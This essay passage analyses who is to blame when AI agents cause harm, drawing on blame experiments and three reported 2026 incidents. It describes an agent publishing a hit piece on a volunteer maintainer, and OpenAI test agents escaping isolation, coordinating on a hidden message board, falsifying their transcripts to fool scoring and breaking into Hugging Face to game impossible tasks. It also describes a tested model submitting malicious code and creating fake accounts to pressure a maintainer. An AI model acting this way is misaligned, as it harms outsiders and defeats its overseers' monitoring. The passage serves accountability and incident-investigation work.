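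John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs somebody. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. The doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for the rest of her life, even though she could not have done better. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to live with that guilt.

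This is a humane argument, but the hospital would still have to decide what the machine should take into account, such as age or the chance of recovery. Those decisions would settle many tragic choices in advance, and whoever makes them should be able to defend them. Danaher's argument also applies only where someone has to do something terrible. The printmaker's business never required a false accusation, so a responsibility gap there would spare nobody a tragic choice.

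A responsibility gap takes away the victim's chance to hear someone admit to having wronged him. Money can't fully replace that. The loss hardly matters when a lift is late but matters a great deal when someone is killed, so it is probably a mistake to judge all gaps alike.

### Two printmakers, one accusation

Suppose the printmaker's neighbour also sells prints. Both women use the same model, give their agents the same instructions and permissions, and go away for the same 30 days. Only the printmaker's agent publishes a false accusation. If each agent has a 26 per cent chance of publishing at least one damaging falsehood in a month, as in the earlier example, the chance that exactly one of them does is about 38 per cent, so this sort of luck would be quite common.

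Many people would blame the printmaker more, even though the two women controlled the same things and made the same choices. If blame depends only on what a person controls, neither deserves more blame than the other. Philosophers call this conflict the problem of moral luck. Kiener (2025) devotes a book to a related puzzle, the "Lorry Driver Paradox", in which three claims each seem true but can't all be true.

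Tracing can't separate the two women either, because it leads back to how they set up their agents, which they did identically. If leaving an agent unchecked for a month was careless, both were equally careless. Zimmerman's solution is that they deserve the same degree of blame, but the unlucky one is to blame for more things. Both are to blame for a careless set-up, and the printmaker is also to blame for an injured reputation. This seems the best account. It also allows for answering, since only the printmaker owes her rival a retraction and an explanation. If both women had been careful, neither would deserve blame, and the printmaker would be in the lorry driver's position.

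It follows, uncomfortably, that we should think worse of many people whose agents have done no harm. Regulators sometimes act on this view, as when the SEC dated Knight Capital's violation to more than a year before its router failed. But people seldom examine a set-up until something goes wrong. The harm is both a result of carelessness and evidence of it, and because the neighbour's agent is identical, the same evidence counts against her.

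### The nearest human

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complicated automated system, a human operator who had very little influence over what happened may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company that built it.

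Suppose the printmaker's business grows, and she hires a student to approve everything her agents write. They send him 2,000 posts in an eight-hour day, which gives him about 14 seconds for each. One of the posts falsely accuses a gallery of fraud. The log shows his name, the time and the word "approved". He is the easiest person to blame, but he could not have checked the claim in 14 seconds, and somebody else decided how many posts he would get. Blaming him would be fair if he had received only ten posts a day and approved them while watching football.

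Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a tendency that could make such mistakes more likely. In four studies, they gave about 1,800 participants a story about a team of two at a bank that made an error with loan applications. The human member's partner was either a colleague or an AI system, and the story did not reveal which of them had caused the error. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more for the human member.

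In the first study, 302 people imagined themselves in the team. They took an average of 48 points of responsibility when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a colleague. In the second, 602 people judged an employee in the team instead. When the team had falsified clients' financial information, participants gave the employee about 65 points alongside an AI and 51 alongside a colleague. For a harmless-looking filing error, the figures were 65 and 54. In the third, 296 people again judged themselves, taking 59 points with an AI and 48 with a colleague. In the fourth, with 601 people, the difference was about nine or ten points whether they judged themselves or someone else.

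In the second study, participants also rated the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this statistically explained a little under half of the effect. That belief is reasonable for many AI systems, and some participants may also have assumed that an employee is supposed to check an AI's work, so the results don't prove that the blame was misplaced. But the slider offered only two candidates, so participants couldn't assign responsibility to the bank that had set up the team or the company that had built the AI. Real investigations can make the same mistake if they consider only the operator and the machine.

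### Five experiments about a hacked bank

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado gave participants much more definite stories in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In each of five studies, someone hacked accounts at a fictional bank. British and American participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much they had caused the losses, how much blame they deserved and how well they could have foreseen the outcome.

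The 50 participants in the first study judged a case in which a user named Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack the bank. They gave the AI 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, compared with 42 and 45 for Brown.

The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. The third, with another 160, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. The average ratings were:

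| Story | Human: cause | Human: blame | AI: cause | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack the bank | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 49 | 78 | 73 |
| AI tells human to hack the bank | 84 | 87 | 56 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 94 | 27 | 26 |

When the AI chose the method, participants' blame of the user fell from 87 to 50. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. In terms of the printmaker's case, participants cared a lot about whether she had asked for the wrongdoing and hardly at all about whether she had set a goal.

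The swap shows that participants judged humans more harshly than AI systems in the same role. A human who made the vague request for money got 50 points of blame, and an AI got 26. The difference was largest for following orders. A human who hacked the bank on instruction got 87, and an AI got 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less able to refuse.

The fourth study, again with 160 people, added the developer. In one version the developer had discovered before release that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway, and in the other the developer had skipped the security tests. Participants held the developer highly responsible for causing the losses in both versions. When the AI had chosen to hack, mentioning the developer significantly lowered participants' ratings of the user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

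In the fifth study, 160 people read the same kind of story with the AI described as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his blame rating fell from 50 in the second study to 28, and his rating for causing the losses fell from 51 to 25. The two studies recruited different participants, so part of the drop could reflect who took part, but the drop is large and the user did exactly the same thing in both stories.

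These results seem to conflict with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants tended to blame the human. The results probably differ because Carro and Lagnado told their participants clearly who had decided what. People apparently blame an AI if they know it chose the crime, but blame the human if they don't know what happened. Early news reports of a real incident will usually leave its cause unexplained, as with the bank's mistake, and that is when an operator most needs protection from hasty blame.

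Carro and Lagnado think their findings count against the responsibility gap, because participants continued to hold humans responsible even when an AI had chosen the means. But Matthias feared that people would blame each other unjustly for things beyond their control, not that they would stop blaming each other. A survey can't show whether the blame it records is just. A score of 74 also doesn't show that participants regarded the AI as a moral agent, since some may have meant only that it had gone badly wrong.

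Such experiments are better evidence about juries, because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. Irrelevant details may easily affect that decision. If the printmaker's lawyer described her agent as a planning model connected to a separate publishing tool, a jury might blame her less for the accusation, even though the description doesn't change what she did to prevent it.

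## Long-running AI agents: three cases and the problem of tracing

The researchers told the people judging the hacked bank case whether the user or the AI had chosen the crime. After a real incident, somebody has to find that out. In three incidents in 2026, AI agents attacked outsiders although nobody had told them to. The people around the agents had very different roles in each case, and the evidence about what they did is very uneven.

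### A volunteer and an anonymous operator

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python program for drawing charts, as a volunteer. In February an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a small change to make Matplotlib slightly faster. Willison (2026) notes that the account was answering a request labelled "Good first issue", which marks tasks suited to newcomers, and that the change was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh declined it under a policy requiring human contributors, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. The agent behind the account, which went by MJ Rathbun, then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping".

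Its operator came forward anonymously six days later, in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set up the agent as "a kind of social experiment", using OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use accounts and tools by itself. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and set its own reminders. After that, the operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the usual answer was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator therefore had regular chances to direct the agent and turned them down.

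The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. Between these two denials, the operator writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is an admission if taken literally. The operator probably left out a "not", but it is awkward that the main evidence about the agent's instructions is an anonymous statement with a likely typing error at the most important point.

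The operator also published the text file that described the agent's personality. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down" for when the agent was right. It prohibited leaking private information and being "an asshole", and added, "Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly for being so tame, since it contains no attempt to get the model to bypass its safety training. The file also invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down was added.

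Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His evidence for the first possibility includes the speed of the research and 59 hours of unbroken activity. The apostrophes are also weak evidence for it, since they are curly in the operator's statement and straight in the agent's posts. But no outsider has seen any logs beyond the record of the agent's activity on GitHub, the website that hosts the project.

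The operator was careless either in writing the combative lines or, if the agent added them, in letting it rewrite its own instructions with nobody reading the changes. The operator's conduct after publication is easier to judge. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only that "you should act more professional", and kept it running for six days. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), a case about a verse on the wall of a golf club, English appeal judges accepted that people who could easily take down a defamatory notice may become responsible for publishing it if they leave it up. By that reasoning, the operator could be responsible for the post even if the operator didn't know about it beforehand.

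Nobody seems to have been held accountable for it. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI, lists both the deployer and the language model as unknown. The agent posted an apology, and Shambaugh thought the operator's own apology half-hearted. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. An anonymous statement gives him some of the explanation that Kiener thinks victims are owed, but he can't question its writer or check its claims.

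### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the second incident, OpenAI alone built the models, designed the test, launched the agents and was responsible for watching them. In July it was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it had switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from doing such work, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another.

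They got past both barriers and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They tried to get a passing score anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack", but not to break into another company's servers.

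For a goal that doesn't mention any wrong, the test suggested earlier was whether the person knew that the agent could reach it only by doing wrong. OpenAI had given some agents goals of exactly that kind, since no honest method could succeed, but it did not know this. The mistake is therefore no evidence that OpenAI intended an attack. It matters more for whether the company was careful, because its agents had already shown what they might do when a task was impossible:

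- On 8 May, an agent tried to get around the internet block because it could not open files it needed. Within a week, other agents were leaving one another notes in a shared store of software packages.
- By 26 May, agents had used a weakness in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden access at around that time.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking evaluation, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
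- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, staff found that somebody or something had taken control of it. They took it offline and blocked the known routes.
- On 7 July, the hacking evaluations started again. Agents reached the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. The next day, it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

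OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says its incident leaders did not realise in early July that the messages between agents mattered. This resembles the unread emails at Knight Capital, except that people at OpenAI did read several of the warnings. One team saw the messages in May, the staff on call saw an alert in June, and the responders saw a compromised system in July. Courts may refuse to find dishonesty by adding up what several innocent people knew, but a company can be careless because it has no way of bringing such warnings together.

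### California's case against OpenAI

State officials began asking questions within weeks. The Iowa Attorney General joined a coalition of states demanding answers and said OpenAI had badly managed a security test. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). That month OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

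California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in the San Francisco Superior Court. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole public shares. He also says its safety promises were deceptive, and he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

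Bonta's main factual claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He counts it as one of 80 known incidents. He also told journalists, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). California's rule against using an AI's autonomy as a defence expresses the same view.

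OpenAI has not publicly blamed the machines. Its spokesman told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that since the incident OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

Other laboratories have the same problem, which is relevant but not a complete answer. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that had sailed into a storm without working radios, Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be careless. OpenAI has a better argument. According to its own report, it had closed the routes it knew about before it restarted the tests, and the agents got out through a separate weakness that nobody had known about. California would probably fail if it had to show that OpenAI could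 have foreseen that particular weakness.

California probably needs to show only that OpenAI could have foreseen the kind of harm. By 7 July, OpenAI's agents had already escaped onto the internet in search of material for their tasks, and had used other people's Hugging Face credentials in the process. An attack on an outside company was then much less surprising than it would have been in April. California is more likely to have difficulty with the nuisance claim itself, because the agents' break-in harmed one company rather than the public. Bonta therefore relies on what such agents might do to critical infrastructure. No court appears to have ruled on any of this yet.

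### A government test that reached a real project

In the third incident, one organisation built the model and another tested it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that nobody was harmed.

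The institute set the task and ran the test, so it had the best chance to prevent the attack. There are good reasons to switch off safeguards when measuring what a model can do, but a test without them has to be run in a closed environment, not on the open internet. The institute could have given the model a copy of a software project with invented maintainers, or held back anything the model tried to send to a real project.

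Anthropic's share of the responsibility comes from the tendencies that training gave the model. Missing cybersecurity safeguards might explain why the model was able to write malicious code, but they don't explain the fake accounts. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The model could be excused if it took the whole exercise for a simulation, and the institute tested something close to this by replaying the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This makes it harder to attribute the whole incident to the way the institute set up the task.

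Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, which suggests that the developer could reduce the tendency. They also wrote more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less because they suspected a test. Separating these explanations would require further work.

If the attack had caused damage, an English court could have held both organisations liable and divided the compensation between them. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, courts divide it according to what is "just and equitable", considering each party's responsibility for the damage. A tester who had asked for a dangerous model, knowing how it tended to behave, should bear a larger share. So should a developer who knew that its model invented people to achieve its goals and didn't warn the tester. Blame doesn't have to be divided, and both organisations may have been fully at fault for different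 things. Each has at least published an account of what happened, which gives the maintainer more information than Shambaugh got.

### What a record has to show

Tracing a harm back to a person's earlier choice takes evidence, and the three incidents show fairly clearly what kind.

Investigators need a log of what the agent did, kept where the agent can't change it. The agents in the OpenAI test extensively researched how to falsify their own transcripts, on the mistaken assumption that the automated scorer would check them for signs of cheating. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. In a court case, such falsification would give both sides a reason to dispute any entry they disliked. A log held by a separate system, such as the website that receives the agent's messages, is harder to dispute. Shambaugh had only logs of this kind, and they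 were reliable for what they covered.

Each entry also needs an identifier that ties it to one agent, and through that agent to the model version and the person who launched the agent. OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same login for the software store, so the login alone could not show which agent had done what. The agents chose names for themselves on the message board, but these could be misread. METR's investigators at first took one for the title of a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent.

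An identifier is of little use to a victim if it leads only to a pseudonym. GitHub's terms allow an automated account if a human accepts the terms for it and takes responsibility for what it does, but that human may be identifiable only by an email address. Publishing every deployer's name would expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A better model is a car's number plate, which strangers can't use to identify the driver but the authorities can use to find the registered keeper after an accident.

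Finally, somebody has to keep a dated history of the agent's configuration. In Shambaugh's case, the history of one short text file would probably show whether the operator or the agent wrote the line about not standing down. A developer's history also has to cover training. OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the attack was trained during the weeks when agents accidentally had access to the message board and the internet. That doesn't prove the model learned the habit there, but an investigator would want to know about it.

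METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these investigations would examine the motives behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations or at least review them. METR's own investigation was not fully independent. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and it admits it was aware that its report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It stands by its conclusions and says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to them.

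Even perfect logs of the agents would not be enough to establish whether OpenAI was at fault. The most revealing entry in the history may be the advice of 27 June that the test could continue, which was a human decision. A record of why staff let the agents continue is more useful than a record of everything the agents did.

### Enforced, instructed or left open

A record of an agent's configuration should distinguish what was enforced in code, what was only requested in a prompt, and what nobody decided. Feng and colleagues' November 2026 study of AI companions, which are agents that people treat as friends or partners, shows how to do this.

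The study's twelve repositories were four companion systems, four assistants built on similar mechanisms, one system that its makers offer for both purposes, and three reusable components. For each, the researchers studied the agent's memory, its persona, its rules for starting contact, its background activity and what it could do outside the conversation, for a total of 60 records. They traced every mechanism to a place in the code and noted whether it was an instruction to the model or a control that the program itself carried out. An AI coding agent drafted the records for the first three repositories. Two people checked its work, then completed the records for the other nine without it.

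The companions and the assistants shared the same basic machinery, but the companions more often stored the model's guesses about the user and the relationship, and more often treated the relationship itself as a sufficient reason to get in touch. If a user says she doesn't want messages at night, one system may have code that blocks them, while another may only store her refusal among its notes about the relationship, where the model may or may not take it into account. The user can't tell which kind of system she has by talking to the agent.

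The researchers read the code but did not run it, so they know what the systems allow but not how often anything goes wrong. Their ten interviewees are also an unusual group. All were women aged 19 to 37 whom the researchers found on social media, nine described their agents as romantic partners, and six had never programmed before they started on their companions. Still, they usually added enforced limits only after something had broken down, and that pattern probably applies more widely.

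The Matplotlib case shows the same distinction. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and this enforced limit protected the operator's personal data. Only written instructions in a text file protected other people. In the OpenAI test, the isolation was supposed to be enforced, but staying within the assigned task was largely up to the agents. METR describes agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway.

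Suppose the printmaker's rival had asked her agent to leave him alone. If she had set up a list of people the agent could not write about, and the software had failed to enforce it, he would hold whoever built the software responsible. If the agent had only made a note of his request, the record would show that she had left the matter to the model's judgment. The record would also show if she had never considered what the agent should do with such requests. Feng and colleagues conclude that accountability has to concern what agents retain, initiate and represent, and whether users can inspect, change and enforce the settings. It is hard to blame a user for relying on her limits if she can't find out which ones are enforced.

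Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tried to turn some of this into guidance for companies in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The agency asks organisations to assess the risks beforehand, limit what an agent can access, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life, and tell end users what they need to know to use it responsibly. It recommends choosing the points at which a human must approve an action, and warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much. It also says organisations should manage an agent's identity so that its actions can be traced to a person.

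The framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. It would have been most useful to a company in OpenAI's position, with staff to assign and systems to connect. It would have done little about MJ Rathbun, because an anonymous hobbyist is unlikely to follow guidance for organisations, and nobody could have checked whether they did.

### When the agents belong to different people

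The operator of MJ Rathbun switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Each provider would have seen some requests and answers, perhaps including a question about a programmer's public work or a draft of an indignant blog post. None of these would look alarming on its own. The evidence is also divided, because each provider keeps its own logs under its own account numbers, and a victim who doesn't know which providers were involved can't ask any of them for those logs.

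Burgess describes how the problem arises even with a single agent. The language model receives a description of the task and returns text, but keeps no memory of earlier exchanges. The software around the model decides whether to act on the text, and uses other people's tools. Burgess's principle is that responsibility lies with whoever chooses to accept something. By that principle, the software's maker can't blame the model for a bad suggestion, and the software must reject false results from the tools. Ultimate responsibility still lies with the agent's owner, but MJ Rathbun's owner is anonymous.

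Tracing is harder when agents work in groups. In the OpenAI test, one agent became a coordinator and sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that came down from this coordinator. Yet OpenAI had given each of these agents its own task, and none of those tasks included instructions to take orders from another agent.

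That was close to the easiest possible case for an investigator, because one company owned the computers, the models and the transcripts. Even so, one person spending half a minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need over 580 hours, or about 15 working weeks, not counting the transcripts. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It also had to reconstruct the times of many messages, and some communication was missing from its data. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 1,200 customers of five companies, nobody would have had the right to see all the records.

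Suppose the printmaker's agent finds such a message board and accepts an assignment from a stranger's agent to post a claim that a certain gallery sells forgeries. Agents belonging to 40 other people do the same. Neither the printmaker nor the stranger asked for this. The stranger's agent came up with the idea while trying to sell her pictures. Removing any one post would have made little difference to the gallery, which raises the same difficulty as the three waste plants. Without identifiers that pass from one agent to the next, as a tracking number stays with a parcel, the gallery would see 41 apparently unconnected accounts making the same claim.

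Burgess suggests that where tracing becomes impractical, responsibility could extend to the AI agents. He imagines that the law might treat an agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. Holding the agents responsible may describe what happened more accurately, but the gallery would have nobody who could pay or publish a convincing retraction. He also suggests that blame might shift towards people who operated their agents under negligent policies, which seems more promising. The printmaker could not have foreseen the stranger, the gallery or the plan. But she either allowed her agent to take instructions from agents she knew nothing about or never considered whether it could, and either failing can be traced to her without reconstructing what happened afterwards.
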